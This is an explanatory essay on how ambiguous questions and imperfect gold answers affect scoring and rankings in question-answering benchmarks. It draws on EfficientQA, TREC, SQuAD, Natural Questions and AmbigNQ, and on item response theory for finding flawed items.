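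Each of three raters first worked out what the question meant, with a web search if necessary, and decided whether it was ambiguous. The rater then marked the answer "definitely correct" if it was right under a usual reading, "possibly correct" if it could be right under some reading, or "definitely incorrect". For questions whose answers change over time, raters assumed that someone could have asked at any time since the web began. An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two raters marked it that way, and as possibly correct if at least two marked it either "definitely correct" or "possibly correct".

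| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Possibly correct | Definitely correct, unambiguous questions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS UnitedQA | 54.00 | 65.80 | 78.12 | 78.24 |
| FB Hybrid | 53.89 | 67.38 | 79.88 | 82.65 |
| FB system | 53.33 | 65.18 | 76.09 | 79.12 |
| Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 50.17 | 62.01 | 73.83 | 72.94 |
| BUT R2-D2 | 47.28 | 58.96 | 70.55 | 69.71 |
| UCLNLP-FB system | 33.44 | 39.40 | 47.37 | 42.06 |
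| NAVER RDR | 32.06 | 42.23 | 54.95 | 49.71 |
| UCLNLP-FB system (29M) | 26.78 | 32.45 | 41.21 | 28.53 |

Microsoft's UnitedQA scored 54.00% by exact match, but the raters judged 65.80% of its answers definitely correct and 78.12% at least possibly correct. Its failure rate therefore ranges from about 22% to 46%, depending on how one treats other readings of the questions.

Two pairs of systems ranked in a different order under human marking than under exact match. UnitedQA led Facebook's Hybrid system by 0.11 points under exact match but trailed it by 1.58 under human marking. In the track for systems limited to 500 MiB, UCLNLP-FB came first under exact match, 1.38 points ahead of NAVER RDR, but NAVER RDR came first under human marking, by 2.83 points, or by 7.58 if possibly correct answers count.

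Under the "definitely correct" standard, UCLNLP-FB's score rose by 18% relative to exact match, the smallest gain of any system, and NAVER's rose by 32%, the largest. The designs of these two small systems suggest a possible reason. UCLNLP-FB stored more than two million question-answer pairs and replied to a new question with the answer to the most similar stored one. The pairs came from Natural Questions, from the competition's development set and from a question generator trained on Natural Questions. NAVER's system instead searched Wikipedia passages and extracted an answer. UCLNLP-FB's stored pairs may have reflected the annotators' habits of wording and interpretation, so exact match would miss fewer of its correct responses.

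Ambiguity explains only part of the difference between exact match and human marking. Min and colleagues examined 50 questions for which raters had marked at least one non-matching answer definitely correct. For 60% of these questions, the answer differed from the gold answer only in wording, such as "around 930 BCE" instead of "about 930 BCE". Ambiguous references to a person, thing or event appeared in 20%, different levels of detail in 14%, open-ended questions in 6% and wrong gold answers in 2%. If these shares also held for UnitedQA's answers, ambiguous references would explain only two or three of the 11.8 points it gained.

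Ambiguity plays a larger part in the "possibly correct" answers. In a similar sample of 50, only 22% of the questions involved mere rewording. Another 20% had ambiguous references, 20% were unclear about the type of answer expected, and 18% had answers that depend on time. But accepting these answers is also generous, because in 8% of the sample the answer probably didn't match what the questioner wanted. For example, when asked what else the United States was facing during the Depression, one system answered "great depression".

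Boyd-Graber and Börschinger found a similar mix in SQuAD. XLNet-123 scored about 98 F1 on the development questions, almost four points more than the original XLNet. They inspected 100 questions on which XLNet-123 had done better and judged about two thirds of these wins spurious. In 56% the two answers were essentially identical and equally good, in 7% the gold list omitted a correct answer, and in 5% the question itself was bad. They didn't inspect the questions on which XLNet had done better, and spurious wins for XLNet would offset some of these. Even so, much of the apparent progress could have come from learning how long the annotators' answers tend to be.

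Human raters also disagree, especially about whether a question is ambiguous. Any two EfficientQA raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 61.3% of the time on whether a question was ambiguous. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 for correctness and 0.23 for ambiguity. The question "who has the most superbowl rings" could be about a player, a team or anyone, including coaches. All three raters called it ambiguous, but each chose a different label for the answer "Pittsburgh Steelers". Two of them marked "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings.

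Min and colleagues then recalculated the scores using only unambiguous questions. They kept a question only if none of the three raters had called it ambiguous and at least three of the five original annotators had given it a short answer, which left 51.5% of the questions. The better systems scored much higher on these. Facebook's Hybrid rose from 67.38% to 82.65%, and the difference between "definitely" and "possibly" correct fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. The weakest system dropped from 32.45% to 28.53%, so the gap between the best and worst systems grew from 35 points to 54.

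This is consistent with the idea that ambiguity narrows the differences between systems, but it doesn't prove it. The requirement for three short answers also removes questions that are difficult for other reasons. And human markers had already given systems credit for some answers missing from the gold list.

Min and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same on the unambiguous questions, which is true for 27 of the 28 pairs of systems. The exception is Facebook's smaller system, which trailed UnitedQA by 0.62 points on the full set but overtook it on the unambiguous questions, by 79.12% to 78.24%. All the percentages fit a subset of 340 questions, which would make the new lead three questions. Removing ambiguous questions therefore made a large difference to these systems' scores but very little to their ranking.

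### When rankings stay stable

Earlier research supports that conclusion. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the American standards institute NIST, began testing question-answering systems in 1999. Human assessors marked every response and often disagreed about whether it answered the question. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, concluded that assessors had legitimate differences of opinion, but that comparisons between systems were still stable.

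In that first year, systems could submit five passages of text for each question, which gave assessors plenty of information to compare. By 2002 they had to give one exact answer, as in most modern benchmarks. In *Evaluating the Evaluation*, Voorhees (2003) checked whether the rankings were still stable. Three assessors independently judged the responses to each of 500 questions. They disagreed on only 11.8% of the 15,948 responses, because most were plainly wrong. Among the responses that at least one assessor didn't mark as wrong, they disagreed on half.

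Voorhees ranked the systems separately by each set of judgments and compared the results with the official ranking. She used Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of systems change order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The average correlation was 0.945 when she ranked systems by the number of correct answers, and 0.930 when she used the official score, which also rewarded systems for being confident about the right answers. She treats values above 0.9 as acceptable but notes that no fixed threshold can guarantee a good evaluation.

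For comparison, the exact-match and "definitely correct" rankings in EfficientQA have a Kendall correlation of 0.86, because 2 of the 28 pairs of systems changed order. With only eight systems, each swapped pair lowers the correlation by 0.07, so this doesn't mean that the competition was less reliable than TREC.

Nearly all the changes in the TREC rankings were between systems with similar scores. Under the official score, pairs of systems swapped places 177 times. Only four of these swaps involved a difference of at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none involved a difference of 0.07 or more. Voorhees also estimated how often a different set of 500 questions would reverse the order of two systems. This would happen about 8% of the time for a difference of 0.05, and less than 5% of the time only for differences of at least 0.07. Assessors' disagreements therefore only reordered systems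 whose scores were too close for the test to rank them reliably.

The formula helps explain this stability. Each assessor judged all the systems' responses to a question, so an assessor who read the question unusually was equally strict or lenient with every system. If the systems' answers fit the assessors' readings about equally often, changing the assessor mostly raises or lowers all the scores together.

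But the TREC result only partly applies to benchmarks with a fixed list of accepted answers. TREC's assessors saw the actual responses and could accept a correct answer nobody had anticipated. Voorhees warns that researchers can't use the stored judgments to score a new system accurately if assessors haven't judged its responses. NQ-open and SQuAD score new models this way, against answers collected years earlier. NIST also corrected the spelling and grammar of its questions and left out requests for definitions, though it didn't try to remove ambiguity.

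However, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that earlier research on ten popular benchmarks showed that even a small share of wrong labels can substantially distort model rankings. This is compatible with the TREC results if the models' scores are close together. A ranking of 50 systems can have a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking and still put the wrong system first. Stable rankings are therefore much more reliable for separating strong systems from weak ones than for deciding which of the two best systems is better.

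### Finding bad questions from the pattern of responses

Plain accuracy gives every question the same weight, including questions that measure little besides luck. Item response theory, which educational testers have used for decades, estimates how informative each question is from the pattern of right and wrong responses. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, applied it to the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, with 161 systems and 11,873 questions. In their fullest one-dimensional model, the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

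λ ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the system's skill and β is the question's difficulty. The question's discriminability, γ, controls how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. Its feasibility, λ, is the highest chance of success that any system can reach. Fitting the model to the responses estimates all four values together.

If a system's skill exceeds a question's difficulty by 2 and γ and λ are both 1, the system has an 88% chance of answering correctly. If λ is 0.5 instead, the chance is 44%, and more skill cannot raise it above 50%. Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate low feasibility with the question "who was the first president" and the gold answer Rajendra Prasad, the first president of India. A system that knew every country's first president would still have to guess which country was meant. For a question like this, λ has much the same role as m in the score formula.

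Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether ranking systems by estimated skill is more reliable than ranking them by accuracy. They drew two separate samples of questions, ranked the systems on each and compared the rankings. At every sample size from 16 to 4,096 questions, the two skill rankings agreed with each other more closely than the two accuracy rankings did. The skill rankings also agreed more closely with the ranking on the hidden test set. The researchers call the improvement modest, and it was greatest for small samples. The method requires every system's response to every question, which often only a leaderboard's organisers have.

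A question's discriminability can also be negative, meaning that stronger systems do worse on it than weaker ones. Rodriguez and colleagues inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups, and found far more flawed or wrong items among those with negative discriminability. One asks "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", and its gold answer is that demand for higher-quality housing increased. Another question, which the model rated low in feasibility, asks for two types of Turing machine. The passage names more types than the gold answer includes, and the format doesn't let a system select two separate pieces of text. Three of the researchers labelled the items, and their agreement was only moderate, so the result is better evidence that the method can help find flawed questions than it is for how common they are.

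Negative discrimination values also occur in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark in which models choose the best continuation of a short description. In an example from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), a weightlifter bends down and lifts a barbell to her chest. In one option she lifts it over her head, and in another she does the same and then drops it. Both continuations are plausible, and the item's discrimination is −0.488.

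Ambiguous questions can be harder to detect than wrong answers. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor et al., 2024) compares an ambiguous question, "What is a capital of Georgia?", with a difficult one, "Who founded Tbilisi?" Equal numbers of people might answer each correctly, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. In item response theory, the ambiguous question should have a discriminability near 0, because skill doesn't help, and the difficult one should be near 1.

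This is an illustration, not a measurement, and it depends on the two readings being about equally popular. Sung and colleagues use a simpler model without feasibility, in which a discriminability of 0 means everyone has a 50% chance of success. That model can't describe a question whose gold reading hardly anyone chooses. They therefore add a separate penalty for questions where their model predicts that skilled people's chances of success will differ. In the four datasets they tested, the penalty changed the average result by only about 1% to 10%.

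Land and Bikel applied a related method to 114 models and seven benchmarks, which mostly covered preferences between responses, mathematics and science. For each question, they tested whether the responses better fit the explanation that very strong models would always match the gold answer or that they never would. A strong language model checked the 200 questions that most clearly fit the second explanation and classified 95% as wrongly labeled. Questions with no single best answer mostly ranked lower, where the method was less precise.

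The score formula suggests why. Strong models should converge on a different answer if the gold answer is wrong, but they split if the question has two balanced readings. That split falls somewhere between what the two explanations would predict.

Poorly written questions tend to be harder for models. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared multiple-choice questions that had at least two writing flaws with the rest, and the flawed questions had a higher estimated difficulty in all four benchmarks that contained both kinds. However, writing flaws include more than ambiguity. In one of the four benchmarks, CommonsenseQA, they affected 96% of the questions, leaving few to compare them with.

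Analyzing models' responses cannot reveal an ambiguity that all the models resolve in the same way. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 questions, 8% of their total, because every generative model gave the same answer. Most of those answers matched the gold label. If any of these questions has a second reading, only someone who reads the question will notice. Response analysis also misses ambiguity when the strongest models are the ones that have best learned the annotators' assumptions. An ambiguous question then appears to separate strong models from weak ones well, and the estimate of skill includes credit for agreeing with the annotators.

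## What repeated annotation of Natural Questions showed

Many people's answers to the same question may reveal ambiguities that models' responses do not. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) collected answers from 25 annotators for each question in a sample of its dataset. The annotators often disagreed about whether a page answered a question at all, even when the answer was good. These results shaped the benchmark's marking rule and its estimate of human performance.

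### How Google built the dataset

The questions are searches of eight words or more that several people typed into Google within a short period. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used simple grammatical patterns to pick out the searches that were probably questions. "Who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s" passed, and so did "american comedian on have i got news for you", which is a question in meaning but not in grammar. They then ran each search through Google, kept it if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results, and used the highest-ranked Wikipedia page as the item's passage.

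About 50 annotators worked on the items, spending 80 seconds on each on average, and looked for a long answer and a short answer. The long answer is the earliest part of the page, usually a paragraph, that contains all the information a reader needs. The short answer is one or more names or phrases inside the long answer, or "yes" or "no". For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about Booth's appearance and the short answer is "jet-black". Annotators enter null for either kind of answer if they find no suitable one. "Why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r" has a long answer, but its short answer is null because no brief phrase explains the signature.

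One annotator answered each of the 307,373 training items. Five annotators answered each of the 7,830 development items and 7,842 test items.

### The screen for bad questions

Annotators first read the question without the page and decided whether it was "good" or "bad". A good question asks for a fact and has an entity or an explanation as its answer. A bad question is ambiguous, incomprehensible, based on a clearly false presupposition, a request for an opinion, or not clearly a request for facts. Annotators looked for answers only to good questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the outcomes for the training data:

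| Outcome | Share of items |
| --- | --- |
| Bad question | 14% |
| Good question, but no answer on the page | 37% |
| Long answer only | 13% |
| Long answer and short answer | 35% |
| Long answer and yes/no | 1% |

The bad questions are still in the dataset, with null as their gold answer. In Google's announcement, also titled *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski and Collins (2019) explain that a system must first decide whether a question is well enough defined to answer, because many are "just too ambiguous to be answered concisely". The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can recognise some kinds of ambiguity, and a model that answers a bad question loses credit even if it interprets the question sensibly.

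The 14% is a poor estimate of how many questions are ambiguous, because it includes four other faults and each judgment comes from one person. It does seem to capture visibly vague questions. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, examined 450 development questions that all five annotators had left unanswered and classified 38% as ill-defined, meaning that a reader can only vaguely guess what the person wanted. One of these was "the judds love can build a bridge album". The ill-defined questions could usually be recognized from their wording alone. A classifier that saw only the question, without the page, wrongly predicted an answer for just 8.5% of them, compared with 33.9% of the factual questions whose answers weren't on the page.

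Annotators judge whether a question is good before they open the page, so the screen can't catch ambiguity that appears only after some reading, as with the release date of the first Harry Potter film. In the remaining steps, annotators only give an answer or a null. The page may also hide the ambiguity. In Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's example of the US hockey team, it gave annotators no reason to think of any other team.

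The screen for good questions let many ambiguous ones into NQ-open. A question enters NQ-open only if at least one annotator gave it a short answer, and annotators gave short answers only to questions they had called good. Every question in NQ-open has therefore passed the screen at least once, yet Min and colleagues found several answers for more than half of the questions they sampled from it.

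### Expert grades

To check the annotators' work, Kwiatkowski and colleagues drew a random sample of 139 items to which an annotator had given a long answer. Four of the researchers, who had written the annotation guidelines, graded each answer separately and then met to agree on a single grade. They saw the question and the selected passage, and chose between three grades:

- Correct: the answer is right beyond a reasonable doubt.
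- Correct but debatable: the answer could satisfy a reasonable person, but a reasonable person could also doubt it.
- Wrong: there is no convincing evidence that the answer is right.

They repeated the process for short answers, without stating a separate sample size.

| Grade | Long answers | Short answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

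The researchers combined the first two grades and reported a precision of 90% for long answers and 84% for short ones. They argue that debatable answers are useful to the person asking and so are essentially correct. Google's announcement gives only the 90%, without mentioning that a third of the acceptable long answers are debatable. The 31% is based on 139 items, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

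An answer can be debatable even if the question is clear. For "who was the first person to see earth from space", an annotator chose a passage about Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961. The experts called this debatable partly because the passage doesn't establish that his capsule had a window. They were also unsure about the question's wording, since "space" and "outer space" might not mean the same thing. For "which type of rock forms on the earth's crust", the passage describes igneous and metamorphic rock, which goes "a long way" towards an answer but leaves room for objections.

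The grades can also miss ambiguity. The experts judged whether one passage answered the question, and a passage can clearly answer one reading of a question, beyond reasonable doubt, even when another reading has a different answer on another page. The 31% measures how often reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular answer is good enough, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of ambiguous questions.

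### Twenty-five annotators per item

Kwiatkowski and colleagues then collected 24 more annotations for each of the 139 items, so that each had 25. For each item they calculated μ, the share of annotators who gave any long answer instead of null. The experts had almost always accepted the original answer when μ was above 0.8 and had usually rejected it when μ was below 0.2. Most of the items in between had debatable answers.

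This pattern makes sense if annotators differ in how much they demand of an answer. Even strict annotators accept a clearly correct answer and almost nobody accepts a clearly wrong one, but only lenient annotators accept a debatable one. Carelessness alone would not produce this pattern, because it would affect clear and debatable items alike.

According to a footnote in the paper, μ was at least 0.4 for 122 of the 139 items, and the experts had accepted 114 of those answers. For the other 17, it gives the share of wrong answers as "over 35% (11/17 annotations)", but 11 out of 17 is 65%. The number of wrong answers was probably 6, which is 35% of 17 and would bring the total to 14 out of 139, matching the 10% in the table of grades.

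The sample contains only items that the first annotator had answered, so an item that 90% of annotators would answer was three times as likely to enter it as one that 30% would answer. The sample therefore under-represents the items that divide people. According to the paper's abstract, the 25-way analysis covers 302 items, but the analysis of μ uses 139. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 139 may be the answered items among the 302, since 49% of all items have a long answer and a random sample of 302 should include about 148 that do.

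Annotators who give an answer agree much more on long answers than on short ones. The most popular long answer to each question accounts for 83% of all long answers, and the top two account for 96%. The most popular short answer accounts for only 64% of short answers, and the top three account for 90%. Some of the variation in long answers does not come from differences in meaning. When asked to "name the substance used to make the filament of bulb", annotators chose seven different passages from the page on incandescent light bulbs, all of which discuss tungsten.

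### Where the right ventricle pumps blood

The most extreme variation in short answers came from "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle", for which Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted 11 distinct, correct answers. The 25 annotators divided as follows:

| Short answer | Annotators |
| --- | --- |
| "to the lungs" | 6 |
| "the lungs" | 4 |
| "lungs" | 4 |
| A more precise phrase, such as one naming the pulmonary valve and arteries | 6 |
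| No adequate short answer | 5 |

These groups allow at most nine different short answers, or ten if null counts as one, so the total of 11 may include separate phrases that the same person selected.

If the six precise phrases are all different, only 37 of the 300 possible pairs of annotators (12%) gave exactly the same response. If all the versions of "lungs" count as one answer and all the precise phrases as another, the share of matching pairs rises to 39%. The remaining disagreements are about how much detail the question calls for and whether any short phrase is good enough.

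"Where" could mean the next blood vessel or the organ the blood is going to, so the question is somewhat ambiguous in granularity. But one response could mention both the arteries and the lungs without misleading anyone, so the question would count as clear under Lee, Park and colleagues' test. Disagreement between annotators suggests that an item needs checking, but someone still has to read the answers to find out why they differ.

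Min and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed only 49.2% of the time on the NQ-open test set, which they attribute largely to ambiguous questions. The same caution applies to this figure, because they compared answers as strings of text, which would also count many of the ventricle answers as disagreements.

Collecting more gold answers helps even when nobody resolves the disagreement. Exact match ignores "the", so the response "lungs" matches the answers of 8 of the 25 annotators. If gold answers are drawn at random from those 25, "lungs" has a 32% chance of matching a single answer and an 88% chance of matching at least one of five.

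### The five-annotator rule

The development and test sets have five annotations per item because Kwiatkowski and colleagues expected five to be much more robust than one and still affordable. Let a = (a₁, …, a₅) be the five annotations, and let g(a) be the number that aren't null. The rule gives a model's answer l a score h(a, l):

- h(a, l) = 1 if g(a) ≥ 2, l is not null, and l equals at least one of the five annotations
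- h(a, l) = 1 if g(a) < 2 and l is null
- h(a, l) = 0 otherwise

Suppose two annotators select different paragraphs, A and B, and the other three enter null. Then g(a) = 2, so the model scores 1 for either A or B and 0 for null, even though most annotators chose null. If the annotator who chose B had also entered null, g(a) would be 1, so null would be the only correct response and A would score 0.

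The researchers chose the threshold of two out of five partly because, in the 25-way results, the experts had accepted 93% of answers when μ was at least 0.4. The threshold protects models from a single annotator's mistake, but on items that divide people, the response counted as correct depends on which five annotators saw the item.

The paper gives enough detail on four items to estimate how much this matters. The last two columns of the table below show the chance that each response would count as correct if five new annotators answered in the same proportions as the original 25.

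| Question | Expert grade of the passage | Gave any long answer | Chose this passage | Passage scores 1 | Null scores 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| who lives in the imperial palace in tokyo | Correct | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | over 99% | under 1% |
| when are hops added to the brewing process | Debatable | 13 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 54% | 16% |
| what did dorothy ask the wizard of oz | Wrong | 9 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 55% | 41% |
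| what does the word china mean in chinese | Debatable | 6 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 27% | 65% |

The rule works almost perfectly for the question about the palace, but its results for the other three questions depend heavily on luck. The passage about Dorothy, which the experts called wrong, is as likely to earn credit as the acceptable passage about hops. The question about China is also ambiguous, since it could be about the origin of the English name or the meaning of the Chinese name, Zhongguo. The passage covers the origin of the English name but doesn't translate Zhongguo, and most annotators entered null.

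In 8% of the 450 unanswered questions that Asai and Choi examined, all five annotators had missed an answer that was on the page. One of these questions was who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* (Vivica A. Fox). Asai and Choi's model sometimes answered such questions correctly and lost credit for it.

NQ-open uses the same annotations but drops the threshold. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) explains that NQ-open counts a response as correct if it matches any answer from any annotator. The official procedure for Natural Questions requires the full set of answers given by any one annotator. If an annotator listed both 1960 and 1980 for the hockey team, "1980" alone would match that annotator's answer in NQ-open but not under the official procedure.

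Without the threshold, NQ-open's test set includes questions that most annotators declined to answer, and these make up 33.9% of the set. Min and colleagues explain that each training and development question had one annotator, while each test question had five. A single short answer is enough to include a question, so one that half of all annotators would give a short answer has a 50% chance of entering the development set but a 97% chance of entering the test set.

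The extra annotators make the test questions harder. They also make the marking more generous, because test questions have an average of 1.8 different gold answers, compared with 1.2 for development questions. Min and colleagues measured the effect of this more generous marking by scoring four systems against only the first gold answer. Scores fell by about 2 to 3 points on the development set and by 9 to 12 on the test set. One system's test score dropped from 41.5% to 29.8% with the same responses.

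### Why a pool of annotators beats one person

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also used the 25 annotations to estimate the best score a model could reach. They set five annotations aside as the gold answers and combined the other 20 into a "super-annotator". If fewer than 8 of the 20 contained an answer, the super-annotator returned null. Otherwise it returned the most common answer.

The F1 scores below use precision and recall calculated over items instead of words. Precision is the share of non-null responses that are correct. Recall is the number of correct non-null responses divided by the number of items that require an answer.

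| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers, one annotator | 80.4 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
| Long answers, 20 pooled | 90.0 | 84.6 | 87.2 |
| Short answers, one annotator | 63.4 | 52.6 | 57.5 |
| Short answers, 20 pooled | 79.1 | 72.6 | 75.7 |

A pool of annotators scores about 14 points higher than a single annotator on long answers and 18 points higher on short ones, although the pool consists of the same kind of people with the same instructions. The difference comes from how each chooses a response. For example, 60% of annotators might choose paragraph A for an item, 10% paragraph B and 30% null. Scored against five random annotators, A is correct 97% of the time, B 41% and null 3%. The pool will almost always return A and score 97%. A single annotator returns A only 60% of the time, so the expected score is 0.6 × 97% + 0.1 × 41% + 0.3 × 3%, or about 63%.

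The best strategy under this rule is therefore to predict what annotators will choose, which can mean giving an answer that most people would reject. Kwiatkowski and colleagues calculate that if everyone who answers an item chooses the same passage, a model should return that passage whenever more than about 31% of annotators would choose it. Above that threshold, at least two of the five annotators are more likely than not to have chosen it.

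Although each training item has only one annotation, a model can learn these proportions from how annotators treated many similar questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that such a model can beat a single annotator, and it can do so without understanding the page any better than a person does.

Pooling has a similar effect in other work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with groups of three people who labeled texts. The models generally agreed more closely with the majority label than with individual people's labels.

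### What counts as human performance

Whether a model has passed human performance on Natural Questions depends on which human score is used. For long answers, the single-annotator score is 73.4 F1 and the pooled score is 87.2. *RikiNet* (2020) reports 74.3 F1 on long answers and 57.9 on short ones, and describes its model as the first single model to beat the single-annotator score on both tasks. It leads by less than one point on each, and its scores come from the hidden test set, while the human scores come from the 25-way sample. The model scored 13 points below the pooled annotators on long answers and 18 below on short ones. Google's page for the dataset calls the pooled scores, which no individual achieved, the "human upper bound" and invites researchers to match "human performance".

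The single-annotator score measures how often one person, working quickly, makes a choice that five others happen to support. It falls whenever an item has several good answers, so it is a poor measure of how well people read. *TyDi QA* (2020), a similar benchmark in 11 languages, had the same problem. Its builders couldn't afford a large pool of annotators for each language, so they compared each annotator with two others. The paper warns that this may underestimate human performance, because annotators can disagree when several answers are correct. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) says more broadly that differences between annotators don't always reflect poor work, and recommends evaluating models against different groups of annotators instead of relying on one score.

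Much of the gap between models and the pooled score comes from deciding whether a question has an answer, which annotators also disagree about. When Asai and Choi gave ETC, a model from 2020, the correct answer type for each question (long, short or none), its F1 on long answers rose from 75.8 to 84.6, less than three points below the pooled score. Without that help, its decisions about whether a question had an answer matched the gold label, which combines several annotators' judgments, 82.5% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other on this only 78.9% of the time.

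The pooled score is a better estimate of the score ceiling than the single-annotator score, but a model could still exceed it. Twenty people's answers give only a rough estimate of how all annotators would answer, and the researchers' cut-off of 8 in 20 is higher than the 31% that their own calculation suggests for accuracy. A model trained on 307,373 annotations might predict the annotators' choices more accurately than the pool does. It would then score above the "human upper bound", partly because it had learned the annotators' habits.

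## Counting ambiguous questions in Natural Questions

Annotators for Natural Questions saw only the page that came with each question, so their answers can't show how many other answers Wikipedia supports. When Min and colleagues built AmbigNQ, they let workers search all of English Wikipedia and asked them to list every plausible answer to questions from NQ-open. The workers found more than one answer for about half the questions. A later automatic count found supported alternative answers for only about one in eight questions from the same source.

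### How workers built the answer lists

Min and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in February and March 2020. Workers had to pass a qualification test and treat the task as a full-time job. They could also check their results on a website and dispute corrections. The work had two stages:

1. Generation. A worker (the generator) gets a question and a search box limited to English Wikipedia, and looks for every plausible answer. If there are several, the generator also writes a version of the question for each one, changing as few words as possible so that only that answer is correct.
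2. Validation. Another worker sees the generators' lists and the pages they opened, and can run new searches. This validator marks each list as correct or incorrect, or combines the valid answers into a new list.

Min and colleagues assigned two generators to each development and test question, and added a validator unless the generators' answers matched exactly, as they did for 37% of questions. Training questions had one generator and no validator, so the annotations for each of these 10,036 questions, out of 14,042 in the dataset, depend on one person's search.

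"Who played kelly on the drew carey show?" is a typical ambiguous question. The gold answer in NQ-open is Cynthia Watros. AmbigNQ also lists Jenny McCarthy, Brett Butler and Anna Gunn, who played other characters with Kelly as a first or last name.

### Scoring a list of answers

Token-level F1 can't compare two lists of answers, so Min and colleagues calculate F1 over whole answers. Suppose a response contains m answers, the gold list contains n, and k of the gold answers appear in the response. Then:

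- precision = k ÷ m
- recall = k ÷ n
- F1 = 2k ÷ (m + n), from the same formula as token-level F1

Different names for the same thing, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", count as one gold answer.

For the question of where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed, the gold list has three answers: Marloes Sands Beach, Gateholm island and the United Kingdom. Three possible responses score as follows:

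| Response | m | k | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marloes Sands Beach; United Kingdom | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Marloes Sands Beach | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Marloes Sands Beach, given twice | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

A model that always answers only one reading therefore loses credit on every ambiguous question, even if its answer is correct. For the question about Kelly, an answer that names only Brett Butler scores 0.40.

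### How many questions had more than one answer

The table shows how many answers the workers found. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Split | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

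The share of questions with more than one answer is 47% in the training set, about 51% in the development set and 56% in the test set. When a question had two different accepted lists of answers, Min and colleagues counted the shorter one, so the development and test figures are slightly low.

The training and development questions come from the same part of Natural Questions, so the difference between them probably reflects the extra annotation. Min and colleagues suggest that a single worker missed some answers. If each worker independently noticed a second reading 70% of the time, two workers together would find 91% of the ambiguous questions.

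The actual increase, from 47% to 51%, is much smaller than that. Two workers' results are unlikely to be independent, since they use the same search engine and probably open many of the same pages. Validators also removed answers, and in 24% of cases they changed the lists because one generator had missed an answer or included an invalid one.

The workers followed the same procedure for the test and development sets. The test set's higher share of ambiguous questions probably comes from NQ-open's original selection, which left the test set with more questions that people disagree about.

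Searching matters more when comparing AmbigNQ with the original annotation. An annotator who sees only Cynthia Watros's page has no reason to look for another Kelly. Most AmbigNQ workers wrote several search queries and opened several pages. The recorded number of pages is an underestimate, because Min and colleagues couldn't track pages that workers reached by clicking links.

The searches also exposed errors in NQ-open. For 29.4% of the development questions, AmbigNQ's list doesn't include the NQ-open answer. Min and colleagues inspected 50 of these:

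| Reason for the mismatch | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The same answer in a different form | 44% |
| The NQ-open answer is wrong and AmbigNQ's list is complete | 22% |
| The answer depends on time | 14% |
| The NQ-open answer is less specific | 10% |
| AmbigNQ misses a reasonable NQ-open answer | 4% |
| The NQ-open answer is wrong and AmbigNQ's list is incomplete | 4% |
| AmbigNQ puts the NQ-open answer into the rewritten questions | 2% |

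For example, NQ-open gives John Fitch as the answer to who first entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Fitch was the earliest-born inventor in it but joined only in 2006, while Thomas Edison joined in 1973. If this small sample is typical, about 8% of the development questions have a wrong gold answer in NQ-open, whether or not they are ambiguous.

### How far the workers agreed

Scoring each generator's list against the other's gives an average F1 of 60.8 on the development set. The lists matched exactly for 37% of questions, so the average for the rest must be about 38. Many of the differences were acceptable, though, since the validator accepted both lists unchanged for another 39% of questions, perhaps because the generators had copied different phrases for the same answer.

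Two of the researchers also annotated 50 of the questions that validators had reviewed, and their answer lists agreed with the workers' lists at 89.0 F1. Agreement is probably higher because judging an answer is easier than finding one. This is good evidence that people can agree on which answers are valid, but weaker evidence that the lists are complete, since the workers and researchers could have missed the same answer.

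Neither figure can be compared with the 49.2% string-match agreement on the NQ-open test set, because answer-level F1 gives credit for partly overlapping lists and accepts alternative names. The AmbigNQ generators also disagreed often, even though they were told to list every answer, so some of the disagreement in NQ-open probably comes from missed evidence as well as ambiguity and wording.

### Does NQ-open understate performance?

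Min and colleagues also used AmbigNQ to argue that NQ-open may "substantially underestimate performance". They inspected 50 responses from their best system, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and writes a list of answers. The system correctly answered 13 of the 20 questions with a single gold answer (65%), compared with the best exact-match score on NQ-open at the time of about 42%.

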